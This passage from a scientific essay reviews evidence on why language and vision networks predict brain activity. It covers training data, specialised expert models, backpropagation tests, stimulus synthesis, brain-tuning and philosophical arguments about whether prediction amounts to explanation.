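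The conflict with Cheng and colleagues has several possible explanations. One study had about 20 hours of recordings per person and the other had about an hour and a half. Yang and colleagues averaged the signal over whole regions, gave BERT only the current sentence as context, and estimated intrinsic dimension from the story itself. Their scores were also very low, averaging at most 0.038 in any large brain network, which left little variation between layers to explain. For the English listeners, Binhuraib and colleagues had found that GPT-2 predicted language areas better than static vectors did, which suggests that the choice of network and context matters. Yang and colleagues' result is still a problem for the claim that intrinsic dimension explains brain scores in language models generally.

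Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*, used the same recordings to find out why most networks seem to match English speakers best. One possibility is that the match depends on the type of language, such as its grammar. Another is that most networks simply learned from English text. To separate the two, they compared LLaMA-2-7B, whose training text was about 90% English, with Baichuan2-7B, which has the same architecture and size but learned from text that was roughly 55% Chinese. They also tested multilingual networks, such as XLM-R. The scores are correlations divided by the noise ceiling:

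| Network | English listeners | Mandarin listeners | French listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| XLM-R | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

The advantage for English reversed in the mostly Chinese network and almost disappeared in the multilingual one. Each language's scans came from a different laboratory, but better scanning at one laboratory can't explain the reversal, because it would have helped both networks.

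Grammar may still play a part. Among networks trained mostly on English, scores were lower the more the listener's language differed from English, even after a correction for the share of training text. But the study covered only three languages, so the team treats this as a pattern to test on ten or more. The best layer also came 1.8 layers later for Chinese than for English, and the gap shrank to 0.7 after the team accounted for how many pieces the network splits each word into. Details like word splitting can shift a layer profile without any difference in the brain, which is another reason to be cautious about explanations based on layers.

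The reversal fits the idea from the section on circular reasoning that text is a common source of the likeness. It doesn't show whether prediction or general features explain the brain scores, because a network trained on Chinese should both predict Chinese words better and learn more useful features of Chinese. The networks' brain scores were higher for languages whose words they predicted better.

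The two studies also differ in how closely the networks match brain activity. For multilingual BERT, Guo and colleagues report raw correlations of 0.15 to 0.17, about four times the highest network average in the other study. They analysed voxels in language areas instead of regions across the whole brain, which may explain some of the difference. Until someone reconciles the numbers, the reversal between matched networks is safer evidence than the exact scores.

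### Specialised models and specialised brain areas

If a network's features are only general, they should help predict all areas that respond to language about equally. Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, tested whether a match can be more specific. They turned each of three language models into six "experts", on the senses, space, numbers, reasoning, social life and abstract concepts. They made each expert either by prompting the model to focus on the subject or by training it further on suitable text. They then tested whether the social expert, for example, best predicts the areas that other studies have linked to social thinking.

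For each brain system, the researchers ranked the six experts by how much better each one predicted activity inside the system than outside it. If experts and systems were paired at random, the matching expert's average rank would be 3.5. The researchers subtracted the actual average from 3.5, so matching experts ranked 1, 2, 2, 1, 3 and 2 would give 3.5 − 1.83 = 1.67.

The recordings came from 62 people in three fMRI data sets. The result was above zero in all 18 combinations of model, method and data set, and significantly above zero in 12. LLaMA averaged 0.49 across all participants with prompting and 0.34 with further training. Prompting doesn't change any weights, so the models must already have had the relevant information.

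The controls are unusually thorough. The team made four kinds of control sets, each with six models. The models were changed at random, given the same mixture of all six subjects, prompted with irrelevant expertise such as typewriter restoration, or trained on odd styles such as pirate English. The real experts beat 95% of the possible pairings from the mixed-subject control in 14 of the 18 combinations. The style-trained models differed from one another nearly four times as much as the real experts did, but not in the brain areas that the subjects would predict. A harder control gave each model only a list of words from its subject. The prompted experts beat this control in seven of nine comparisons, and both exceptions involved the Qwen model.

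The effect is small, however. Averaged over everyone, the matching expert's correlation inside its brain system was only about 0.001 higher than that of the others. Choosing favourable settings, such as the layer, also made the effect look larger. After the same selection, wrongly paired experts still averaged 0.31, compared with 0.55 for correctly paired ones. This difference is significant, so the specificity seems real, but it explains very little of why language models predict brain activity.

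Better predictions also don't show that the models perform the functions in question. A numerical expert might better predict activity in number areas because its activations emphasise the parts of a story that concern quantities, and people think about quantities when they hear those parts. Overall accuracy barely changed, so averaging over the whole brain would have hidden the effect.

### Size, training and experience in vision

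Vision researchers can separate the possible causes more easily because they can train similar networks on very different pictures. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained eight versions of DINOv3, a transformer that learns from images without labels. They compared the models with fMRI recordings from eight people who each saw up to 10,000 scenes and MEG recordings from four people who saw 22,500 images.

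Training made the largest difference. The average fMRI score rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 after it, and the best voxel reached 0.45. Size mattered less. Among networks trained on the same 1.7 billion images, the score rose from 0.096 with 21 million weights to 0.107 with 1.1 billion, mostly because the larger networks were better at predicting activity in higher brain areas.

To test the effect of experience, the team trained three copies of one network on 10 million images each: one on ordinary photographs, one on satellite pictures and one on microscope pictures of cells. Training raised the brain scores of all three, so some of what they learned must be common to many kinds of image. But the copy trained on ordinary photographs matched the brain best, even in V1. We would expect this if networks and brains become similar partly by learning from similar scenes.

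After training, the network's early layers also best predicted early MEG responses and its later layers later ones, with a correlation of 0.96 between depth and timing. Before training, this correlation was negative. Deeper layers also tended to match areas further from V1, though this correlation was only about 0.4. This shared order is some evidence for shared computation, but St-Yves and colleagues showed that a network can predict visual areas accurately without this hierarchy.

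The network came to match V1 early in training and the frontal areas much later. The areas it matched late are also thicker, expand more during childhood and respond more slowly. Raugel and colleagues suggest that training may therefore mimic how the visual system develops. However, these properties tend to change together between sensory and frontal cortex, so the correlations are not independent evidence for this idea.

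The untrained score of 0.03 comes from a transformer, and other architectures may start out closer to the brain. A convolutional network has a structure that suits pictures even before training. But its untrained score could also come from having many varied features. Elmoznino and Bonner found a link between effective dimensionality and IT scores, and it also held among untrained networks, most of them convolutional. Results from Canatar and colleagues suggest that training adds more than variety.

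### Whether the brain learns in the same way

Networks and brains might also match because they learn by the same procedure. Networks learn by *backpropagation*, which starts from the error at the last layer and works backwards, computing numbers called *gradients* that determine how to adjust the weights. If the brain does something equivalent, gradient-like signals should travel down its visual areas after the response to an image has travelled up.

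Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, looked for such signals in the same fMRI and MEG data sets. They computed the gradients for each image and used them to predict the brain's responses, as others use activations. This worked in all eight vision networks they tried. The gradients also predicted some activity that the activations did not, mainly in higher visual areas and between 0.5 and 1.7 seconds after the image appeared.

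The gradients didn't match brain activity in the order backpropagation predicts, though the score alone would have looked like evidence for backpropagation in the brain. Gradients from all the layers matched the MEG signal best at the same moment, instead of one after another from the last layer to the first. In the fMRI data, gradients from late layers tended to match early visual areas, the opposite of what the team expected, though the correlation was weak (−0.27).

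People looking at pictures in a scanner may not be learning much from them, so the brain could still use a similar procedure at other times. It could also learn from errors in some other way. The experiment does show that a signal can predict brain activity even when the process that produced it doesn't resemble the brain's in time or space.

### What the data separate

For language, the evidence suggests that networks predict brain activity mainly through rich features in their middle layers rather than explicit guesses about the next word, at least in GPT-style networks. Word meaning seems to matter more than syntax, though leakage leaves some doubt. The preference for English appears to come mainly from the training text rather than the language type. For vision, training and the kind of images both affect how well networks predict brain activity, and the only direct test of backpropagation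 produced evidence against it.

These language studies don't show whether prediction is special as a way of learning language, because the networks that predict words best also tend to have the most general features, and none of the studies trained networks on identical text with different objectives. If a network trained only to translate matched brain activity as well as GPT-2 does, prediction would look like one of several objectives that work. If it matched much worse despite having equally general features, the case that the brain and the word-predicting networks share an objective would be much stronger.

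The accounts also differ in which of the five claims from the start they would support if they were true:

| Account of the match | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Both systems learned by predicting words | Shared computation, in the sense of solving the same problem, and perhaps explanation |
| Both have general features of language | Shared information |
| Both represent word meanings | Shared information, mostly about words |
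| Both build abstract descriptions of meaning | Shared information, and shared computation if they build them by similar steps |
| The network learned from text in the listener's language | Shared information |
| Both learned from similar scenes | Shared information, and perhaps an explanation of why the brain has these features |
| Both learn by backpropagation | Shared computation during learning |

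All of the accounts in the table would support the prediction claim, which they take as given. None directly supports shared geometry, because all of these studies compared networks with brains through a fitted regression, which can stretch and mix the network's features. The best-supported accounts mostly support the claim that networks and brains share information. The accounts that would justify saying that a network works like the brain have the weakest evidence.

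## What experiments that intervene add

Most of the studies so far compared a network and a brain without changing either, using stories or photographs that weren't designed to separate competing explanations. In such a study, we know that the story causes the brain response, but it's much harder to find out which of its properties does, because the properties of natural language tend to vary together.

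*Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) gives an example. Language models that have only received text can predict activity in the auditory cortex. Words with more letters usually have more speech sounds, so a network that represents the number of letters can predict activity in a brain area that responds to the sounds. Researchers can test this explanation by changing the stimulus, using words such as "though" (six letters, two sounds) and "taxi" (four letters, five sounds). They can also change the network. When Toneva's group located and disrupted a text model's information about word length, the model could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex.

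Changing the stimulus tests what the brain responds to, while changing the network tests what its brain score depends on.

### Images and sentences that control a brain area

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, used a vision network to control neurons in area V4 of monkeys. A program can use an encoding model to compute how a small change in each pixel of an image would alter the predicted response at a recording site, adjust the image accordingly, and repeat. This resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

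The team tried to push a site's firing beyond the highest rate that natural images produced, and succeeded for most sites. They also tried to activate one site while keeping all the others at their baseline, which worked only partly for sites that respond to overlapping parts of the image.

This is a harder test than predicting responses to held-out photographs. The synthetic images look quite different from the photographs used to fit the model, so a regression that relied on accidental correlations among photographs would often fail on them.

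Tuckute and colleagues (2024) did something similar with language in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*. They fitted a GPT-based encoding model to brain responses to 1,000 sentences and used it to find new sentences predicted to produce very strong or very weak responses. The sentences had the intended effects in people whose recordings were not used to fit the model. The responses depended strongly on how surprising and well-formed a sentence was. However, the team controlled the language network as a whole, so the experiment reveals little about what its parts do.

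### Stimuli that set models apart

Avitan and Golan recommend testing networks on stimuli for which the networks make different predictions. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) had already generated such images, which they called *controversial stimuli*. For example, a program can adjust an image until one network confidently classifies it as a 3 and another as a 7. People then judge the image, and at least one of the networks must fail to predict their judgment. In tests with handwritten digits and small photographs of objects, networks that model how images are distributed predicted people's judgments better than networks that only learn to assign labels, but no network fully explained the judgments.

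*Metamers* test a single network. The term comes from colour vision, where two physically different lights can look identical. To make a metamer for a network, a program starts with noise and changes it until a chosen layer has almost the same activations as it has for an image such as a photograph of a dog. If people's visual systems ignore the same differences as the network, people should see a dog in the metamer.

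Feather and colleagues tried this in 2023 with many networks for vision and hearing. People often could not recognise metamers made from the late layers. Changes to the networks made the metamers easier to recognise, but people still recognised them less well than the networks did.

The fitted weights in an encoding model can hide large differences between a network and a brain, and metamers avoid this weakness. If two images produce identical activations in a layer, any regression on that layer must predict identical brain responses, whatever its weights are. But if a person sees a dog in one image and noise in the other, their brain must respond differently somewhere. The layer can't fully account for those responses, however well it predicts responses to ordinary photographs. A metamer test can't identify the right network, though, because a network could ignore the same differences between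 images that people ignore and still process them differently from the brain.

### Training a network to predict the brain badly

Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, changed the networks instead of the stimuli. They asked whether a language model needs the information that predicts brain activity in order to process language well. To find out, they tried to remove this information while keeping the model's ability to predict words.

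They used small versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama and two sets of fMRI recordings. In one, eight people read a chapter of *Harry Potter*, and in the other, six people read 11 stories from a radio show. They attached a linear readout to each network and trained the readout to predict voxels in language areas. The training minimised

0.1 × (language error) + 10 × (−average r²)

where r is the correlation between a voxel's predicted and recorded responses. The readout learned to make r² large. On the way back into the network, however, the program reversed the sign of the gradient from the brain term. The network's own weights therefore changed in the direction that made the readout's job harder, while the language term kept word prediction intact. Squaring r matters because a correlation of −0.5 is as informative as one of 0.5. Without the square, the network could have lowered r simply by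 turning positive correlations into negative ones.

This kind of training might damage a network whatever the target, so Merlin and Toneva gave a control network the same training with the scans in random order. They compared only pairs in which the *brain-misaligned* network predicted brain activity significantly worse than its control but did not differ significantly from it in language modelling.

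They then tested the networks on more than 200 language datasets, covering syntax, meaning, word forms, reasoning and discourse. In each test, they trained a classifier to predict a property of the text, such as a word's part of speech, from the network's activations. A network won a comparison if its classifiers did significantly better.

The control networks scored higher significantly more often overall, and the difference was also significant for BERT and Llama with each set of recordings. For GPT-2, it was not quite significant with the *Harry Potter* data (p = 0.055), and the results with the radio stories were inconsistent, probably because the training had removed less of the brain-related information. Performance fell most on syntax and meaning, but when the team averaged over all six combinations of network and recordings, the difference was not significant for any single area of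 language.

Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence. I don't think the experiment shows this, because the training could have removed general information about language. The readout uses anything that predicts the voxels, including word meanings and probably simple features such as the number of words in a scan. The reversed gradient suppresses whatever the readout uses. Some of the 200 datasets test for this kind of information, including sentence length and which words a sentence contains. A network that lost it would do worse on them even if the information had no special connection to the brain.

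The control doesn't rule this out. Once the scans are shuffled, no property of the text consistently predicts them, so the training has no particular linguistic information to suppress. A better control would suppress the information that predicts some other signal related to the text, such as static word vectors or the activations of another network. If that did as much damage, brain recordings would be just one of many signals that track useful properties of language. Shuffling individual scans also destroys the slow drift that neighbouring scans share. Shifting the whole recording by several minutes would break its link to the text but keep the drift.

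It is also unclear how much information the training removed, because the network may have kept the information in a form that the linear readout could not detect.

The experiment provides causal evidence for a version of the shared-information claim, since suppressing what predicts activity in language areas also suppresses information needed for language tests. It also bears on whether networks match the brain because they predict words. The misaligned networks predicted words about as well as their controls but had lower brain scores, so predicting words well doesn't guarantee a high brain score.

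### Training networks on brain recordings

*Brain-tuning* does the opposite, training a network further so that its activations predict brain recordings better. Merlin and Toneva brain-tuned the same networks by leaving out the gradient reversal. The tuned networks did better on the language tests than the controls in all six combinations, and significantly better than the original networks in four of the six. However, the tuned networks had extra training on the text of the stories as well as on the scans, and the original networks had neither. The team would need networks with extra training on the stories alone to isolate the effect of the brain data.

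Toneva reports that brain-tuned speech models can predict the brain activity of new people listening to new stories. The tuned models also match the brain's order of processing more closely than the original models do. She suggests treating networks as "model organisms", like mice or fruit flies. Researchers didn't build the networks to express a theory, but they can alter them and study what changes. She also proposes examining the parts of brain-tuned networks to find new hypotheses about the auditory cortex. However, tuning a large model takes more brain data than a single study usually provides.

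After brain-tuning, a high brain score shows that the training worked. It can no longer show that the network and the brain became similar independently. If researchers then interpret the brain through the tuned network, they could be using each system to justify their interpretation of the other, as the section "When the reasoning is circular" describes. Testing predictions on new people and stories guards against overfitting, but most of the same confounds remain. A hypothesis from a tuned network therefore needs a new experiment, preferably with stimuli for which it and simpler explanations predict different results.

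In *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning*, Xiao, Du and Lin (2026) used fMRI recordings from ten people who judged 70 short logical arguments, many with made-up words. Each argument gave premises, such as "All blons are pink; all pink things are young; Ken is a blon", and then a conclusion to accept or reject. Ten language models judged the same arguments.

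The models reached about 76% of the noise ceiling in brain areas linked to deductive reasoning, but only about 27% when the team analysed the two types of argument separately. Much of the higher figure therefore came from distinguishing the two types, which differ in wording. Even untrained networks scored above zero on the combined set, but close to zero within each type.

The team then used the recordings to correct the models' mistakes. They fitted a regression with weights W to predict a person's voxel responses from a layer's activations x. For a problem that the person had solved and the model had not, they shifted x in the direction that made Wx more similar to the recorded response y. They checked the model's answer every few steps and stopped when it was correct.

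In six models, every wrong answer could be corrected with the signals of at least one of the ten people. This was easier to achieve because each question had only two answers and the procedure stopped at the first success. With one person's signals, the procedure corrected between 52% and 86% of the errors. A similar procedure with fewer steps also made as many as 37.6% of initially correct answers wrong. Still, real recordings worked better than random data, especially when the team allowed only small shifts. For four of the six models, the average of the successful shifts also improved accuracy on new problems.

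In a more practical test, the team trained the models on the correct answers, with or without the brain signals. Adding the signals raised accuracy on new problems by an average of 2.2 percentage points (range 0.5 to 6.4). Replacing the recordings with random data also helped somewhat, so part of the gain came from the method rather than the brain signals.

The recordings might have contained the answers, since participants pressed one of two buttons and the selected brain areas include parts of the precentral gyrus, where the motor cortex lies. But when Xiao and colleagues replaced the recordings with the correct labels, the models did no better than with random data. This makes it less likely that the recordings helped the models by revealing which button participants pressed, though brain activity could still carry other information about the problem, such as how hard it was.

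The improvement doesn't show that the models came to reason more like people. Their brain scores, measured in the usual way, did not consistently rise after the training. So a network can gain useful information from brain recordings without becoming more like the brain overall.

### Turning a prediction into words

An encoding model that can be used to control a brain area may still be uninterpretable. *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories* (Antonello, Singh and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that produces a short description of what a voxel responds to and then tests the description in the scanner. The researchers began with encoding models for three people who each listened to about 20 hours of stories.

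For each voxel, they first find the one- to three-word phrases with the highest predicted responses. GPT-4 proposes what a sample of these phrases have in common, such as "food preparation". It then writes new phrases to fit each proposal, and the team keeps the proposal whose phrases have the highest predicted responses as the voxel's description. GPT-4 then writes a story in which each paragraph is about one voxel's description, and the same person reads it in the scanner. If the description is right, the voxel should respond more to its own paragraph than to the others.

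Several opaque systems take part in this process:

| Step | What does the work | What checks the result |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a voxel's response | A language model's activations and fitted weights | Scans of the person hearing other stories |
| Describe the best phrases | GPT-4 | The encoding model |
| Write a matching paragraph | GPT-4 | A language model and the encoding model |
| Test the paragraph | A person reading in the scanner | The recorded response |

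In the middle two steps, networks check other networks. A person can read the description and the paragraph and see whether they match, but can't tell from them whether the voxel responds to that subject. Without the new scans, which test the description against the brain itself, a mistake in the encoding model could pass every check.

The team tested 17 voxels per person, choosing ones that the encoding models predicted well and for which models built on two different networks agreed. Of the 51 voxels, 41 responded more to their own paragraph than to the others. Averaged over all 51 voxels, the difference was 0.198 standard deviations. The effect was significant in each person but modest compared with the estimated maximum, which was between 0.4 and 0.7 for most voxels.

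The results for one person show how much the descriptions varied in quality. The response rose by 0.79 for "measurements" and 0.60 for "food preparation", but fell slightly for "emotion", "surprise" and "hair & clothing". The paragraphs matched their descriptions and the encoding models predicted higher responses, so Antonello and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to errors in the encoding models. The method worked better for voxels where the two encoding models agreed more closely.

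The method also worked for whole brain areas. For example, paragraphs about body parts raised activity in an area already known to respond to bodies. In the prefrontal cortex, the team looked for small regions that nobody had reported before and tested those with stable descriptions. In one person, 47 of 73 regions responded significantly to their paragraphs, and in another, 21 of 128 did. Some regions had similar descriptions and locations in both people, including regions that responded to dialogue, times and measurements.

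The most demanding test involved three brain areas that all respond to places. Stories written for one area also activated the other two, so the team searched for descriptions that would activate one area but not the others. This resembles using controversial stimuli to distinguish networks, but applied to brain areas. Location names selectively activated the retrosplenial cortex, and unappetizing foods the parahippocampal place area. The description for the third area, "spatial positioning & directions", still activated all three.

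The same search found no text that would activate one of five language regions while suppressing the others. This supports the view that these regions do similar things, but the search could miss a difference that the encoding models don't represent or that is too fast for fMRI to detect.

Microsoft Research's *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments*, which announced that *Nature Neuroscience* had accepted the paper, overstates the result when it says that a region "lights up only if the explanation is right". Many voxels also responded to paragraphs written for related descriptions, such as directions and locations. A paragraph about measurements contains many number words, and a voxel might respond to those rather than to measurement itself. To tell the difference, researchers would need more paragraphs, for instance about counting people or about sizes without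 any numbers.

### Control without a mechanism

"Whether you understand how the model works or not, it's already useful," one of the V4 researchers said, according to Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity*. This is reasonable if the aim is to activate a group of neurons. But because control doesn't require understanding, successful control is limited evidence about mechanism.

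The experiment can rule out networks that make wrong predictions about unusual images. It can't distinguish between two networks that predict the same response to every possible image by different steps, because they will produce the same synthetic images and control the neurons equally well.

A description in words has a similar limit. The result about unappetizing foods doesn't show that the parahippocampal place area exists to represent bad food, because the team searched for whatever separates this area from two others, and a difference between areas may not describe well what any of them does. One voxel got the description "birthdays", but Antonello and colleagues think it more plausibly responds to something broader, such as social gatherings.

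Most voxels also seem to respond to more than one thing. When the team predicted each voxel's response from the answer to a single yes-or-no question about the text, the average correlation was 0.056, compared with 0.104 for the full encoding model. When they tried to activate each voxel with two different descriptions, usually only one worked. They warn that a different encoding model could lead to a different, equally valid description.

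These experiments change brain activity only through what a person or monkey sees or reads. They can therefore show that a property of the stimulus raises activity in an area, but not what the rest of the brain does with that activity. To find out, researchers would have to alter the activity directly, for example with electrical stimulation, and check whether later areas and behaviour change as the network predicts.

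## Whether a model that predicts also explains

The strongest of the five claims is that a network explains why the brain responds as it does. Statisticians say that a model "explains" whatever variance it predicts, which makes this claim sound easier to show than it is. A network can explain half the variance in a brain area in this sense without anyone learning why the area responds that way. Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about what more a network would need, partly because they disagree about what an explanation is.

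### Reasoning backwards from the score

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, wrote out the reasoning they found in published papers as a formal argument:

1. If a model correlates with data from human brains or behaviour, it does what humans do.
2. This model correlates with the data.
3. Therefore, it does what humans do.

The argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if both premises are. But Guest and Martin think the first premise is false, and that nobody would explicitly defend it for a system as complex as the brain. The plausible version runs the other way:

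1. If a model does what humans do, it correlates with human data.
2. This model correlates with the data.
3. Therefore, it does what humans do.

The first premise is reasonable, but the conclusion doesn't follow. If it has rained, the street is wet, but a wet street doesn't prove that it has rained, because someone may have washed it. Logicians call this mistake *affirming the consequent*.

Different mechanisms can carry out the same function, a principle called *multiple realizability*, so a network can match the data without working like a brain. Guest and Martin give the example of two mantelpiece clocks that look identical and show the same time, although one runs on clockwork and the other on a microchip. The clockwork one needs winding, but we can't conclude that the digital one does.

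Brain scores compare the insides of two systems, not just their behavior, but the insides can also match when the mechanisms differ. Suppose the clockwork has a wheel that turns 6 degrees every second, and the chip counts the seconds from 0 to 59 in six binary digits. An encoding model that weights these digits by 192, 96, 48, 24, 12 and 6 will predict the wheel's angle perfectly. This would show that both clocks keep track of seconds, as any clock with a second hand must, but not that the chip contains wheels.

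Guest and Martin also noticed that researchers apply the first argument selectively. If correlating with human data meant doing what humans do, then a model that doesn't do what humans do couldn't correlate with human data. Networks clearly differ from people on adversarial images, which are altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network label a panda as a gibbon, for example. Yet researchers usually conclude that the network needs better training or a better design, not that it fails to match human data. This may be sensible, but it is hard to see what could count against a network if researchers treat its successes as evidence for it and its failures only as reasons to adjust it.

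Guest and Martin accept the use of networks as models, but they want researchers to state the direction of their inference and whether their claim is about a function or about the mechanism behind it.

### How much a high score should change our minds

One reply is that scientists rarely prove anything by deduction. When a theory makes a successful prediction and we become more confident in it, we are reasoning from the consequent, which is fine if we claim only that the theory has become more probable. Guest and Martin partly accept this. They point out that inference to the best explanation has the same logical form as affirming the consequent, and that adding "may" can make the argument probabilistic. But they add that choosing the best explanation works only if we have some good ones to choose from, and we may not yet have any for the brain.

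We can work out how much a high score should matter. Let S mean that a network shares the brain's mechanism and H that it gets a high brain score. By Bayes' theorem,

P(S | H) = P(H | S)P(S) / [P(H | S)P(S) + P(H | not S)P(not S)]

Suppose, for illustration, that our initial probability that a network shares the mechanism is 0.20. Suppose also that a network that shares it has a 0.9 probability of a high score, and one that doesn't has a 0.7 probability. Out of 100 such networks, 20 share the mechanism and 18 of those score high. Of the other 80, 56 score high. So 18 of the 74 high-scoring networks share the mechanism, and a high score raises the probability from 0.20 to only about 0.24.

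We would learn more from a low score. Only 2 of the 20 networks with the right mechanism score low, compared with 24 of the other 80, so the probability that a network has the right mechanism would fall to 2/26, or about 0.08.

The result depends mostly on how often the wrong networks score high:

| Probability of a high score with a shared mechanism | Probability of a high score without one | Probability of a shared mechanism after a high score |
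|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.24 |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.69 |

Making the test harder for wrong networks to pass helps far more than making it perfectly reliable for the right one. The model recovery results suggest that wrong networks are likely to pass when the test is an ordinary brain score, since networks with the wrong architecture often score about as well as the right one. Leakage and confounded stimuli make wrong networks even more likely to pass.

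Testing the network on more data sets helps much only if the tests are independent. Five independent high scores would raise the probability that the network is right from 0.20 to about 0.47. But if a wrong network passes the first test because it has many varied features, it will probably pass the other four for the same reason, and the probability will stay much closer to 0.24.

We also can't really measure the second number. We can check how often the wrong networks we have built score high, but "not S" includes every other mechanism, and nobody has thought of most of them. This is Guest and Martin's worry about the best explanation in another form.

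### What would have to match

The calculation assumes that a network either shares a brain's mechanism or doesn't, but no network has the same parts as a brain at every level of detail, so we have to decide which parts must match.

In 2011, the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver argued that a model explains something only if its variables correspond to identifiable parts, activities and organisational features of the real mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables correspond to causal relations between those parts. According to *Dynamical Models and Explanation*, Kaplan and Craver also hold that mathematical models explain more as they include more relevant detail, and that all explanations in neuroscience are mechanistic. Others object that some mathematical models explain without referring to a mechanism.

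The chip fails Kaplan and Craver's test as a model of the clockwork, because none of its six digits corresponds to a wheel. Vision networks seem to fail it too. Their units don't fire spikes, and an encoding model matches each neuron to a mixture of many units.

Cao and Yamins accept the demand in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* but think that critics apply it at the wrong level of detail. No two monkeys have neurons that match one to one in the higher visual areas, yet we still say that their IT cortices work the same way. Neuroscientists already ignore many differences when they compare animals, and Cao and Yamins want to judge models by the same standard. They propose two requirements.

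The model has to be *runnable*, meaning it takes the same kind of input as the real system and produces the behaviour of interest, including on new inputs. This requirement prevents researchers from leaving out too much. A diagram with one box for each brain area may be informative, but it isn't runnable because it can't take a photograph as input and produce the name of an object.

The same kind of mapping that matches two brains to each other must also match the model to a brain. Cao and Yamins give the example of a network with a single, enormous hidden layer, which has been proven mathematically to be able to approximate anything a deep network computes. Such a network might name objects perfectly, but matching it to a monkey's visual areas would require a very different kind of mapping from the one that matches the visual areas of two monkeys. They conclude that some deep networks are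 reasonably good mechanistic models of the visual system, at a suitable level of abstraction.

The mapping requirement works for the clocks. Two clockwork clocks of the same make match wheel for wheel, so a model of them must too, and the chip fails although it predicts the wheel perfectly. But when Cao and Yamins wrote, nobody knew the right mapping for brains, because no experiment had recorded enough neurons from enough animals. They provisionally used linear maps for V4 and IT and noted that these are probably too loose. A linear map can mix the responses of V1's edge detectors into a set with no edge detectors, and it can change the share of IT cells that prefer faces. Thobani and colleagues later tried to solve this problem by searching for the strictest mapping that works between animals.

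Another weakness is that researchers can check both requirements by comparing responses, without changing anything in the brain. Comparing responses is not enough to test the causal part of Kaplan and Craver's demand, because two systems can respond alike to every stimulus in an experiment even though their parts affect one another differently.

*Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (Suzuki and Sugawara, 2026) applies the same two requirements to language models and finds that they don't yet meet either. Language models do well on grammar tests, but their predictions underestimate how much people struggle with sentences that mislead the reader about their structure. They also learn from thousands of times more words than a child hears. The mapping requirement is hard even to test. In vision, researchers know roughly the order of the brain areas, so they can check whether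 a network's layers follow it. The stages of language processing are much less certain, and neuroscientists don't even agree on where the two classic language areas, Broca's and Wernicke's, begin and end.

Suzuki and Sugawara still think language models can help explain language by providing *how-possibly explanations*, which show one way something could arise. These are weaker than *how-actually explanations*, which identify the mechanism that really produces it. Suzuki and Sugawara's example of a how-possibly explanation is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Schelling placed two kinds of counters on a grid and moved any counter that had too few neighbours of its own kind. The grid became segregated even when only about a third of a counter's neighbours had to be of its own kind. The model shows that segregation doesn't require strong prejudice, though it doesn't show why any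 real city is segregated.

Some linguists hold that children couldn't learn grammar without inborn knowledge of it. A network that learned grammar without such knowledge would be evidence against this, whether or not it resembled a brain. The evidence so far is mixed. Some networks that learned from at most 100 million words, about what a child hears by age 13, did as well on tests of grammar and understanding as networks that learned from trillions. However, many of the best went through the same text hundreds or thousands of times.

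The 2014 monkey study strongly supports a how-possibly explanation of vision, because it shows that optimising a system to recognise objects can produce responses like those in IT. For a how-actually explanation, we would also need evidence that IT came to respond as it does because it was optimised for recognising objects.

### Controlled experiments or benchmark scores

In a widely discussed 2022 critique, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues call for researchers to test specific hypotheses about vision with controlled experiments instead of trying to raise benchmark scores. They argue that people who build network models have paid too little attention to the many peculiarities of human vision that psychologists have documented. For instance, people mostly recognise objects by their shape, while standard vision networks rely more on texture. If a picture shows a cat with an elephant's skin, people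 will usually see a cat, but a standard network will tend to label it an elephant.

The altered picture separates two features that appear together in ordinary photographs. A controlled experiment lowers the probability that a wrong network will pass, which is the most important number in the calculation.

Supporters of networks reply that the preference for texture counts only against particular networks. Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) state this position in the title of their commentary, *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language for expressing computational hypotheses*. On this view, a failed experiment doesn't refute deep networks in general, just as a wrong equation doesn't refute algebra. Crook and Kästner take a similar view. They would provisionally keep the idea that the visual system builds complex features from simple ones, drop the strong preference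 for texture, and vary the architecture and training to see which properties matter.

This reply is fair, but a language can't be right or wrong, so it can't explain anything either. If deep networks are a language, a high score can support only the hypothesis that a particular network expresses, and researchers have to state that hypothesis before they run the experiment. Otherwise they are again counting the successes and adjusting after the failures.

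### Whether better prediction costs understanding

Chirimuuta argues that neuroscientists have been giving up understanding to get better predictions. The argument relies on the philosopher Henk de Regt's criterion that scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations.

Chirimuuta applies this to methods that use activity in the motor cortex to work out where a person or animal intends to move an arm. One method from the 1980s assumes that each neuron has a preferred direction and fires fastest before movements in that direction. To predict the movement, we add up the preferred directions, weighting each by how fast its neuron is firing. If a neuron that prefers "down" fires at 10 and one that prefers "left" fires at 3, the arm should move about 17 degrees to the left of straight down. The method makes false assumptions,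 such as that the preferred directions are spread evenly, but it works surprisingly well. It is also easy to see that if the "left" neuron fires faster, the predicted movement will shift further left.

Recurrent networks now decode intended movements better than the standard linear methods, but nobody can make this kind of rough prediction about them. The same has happened with models of the retina. The older models, which add up the light in different parts of the visual field, predict responses to dots and bars well but responses to natural scenes badly. Convolutional networks do much better on natural scenes, but nobody can easily say what function they have learned.

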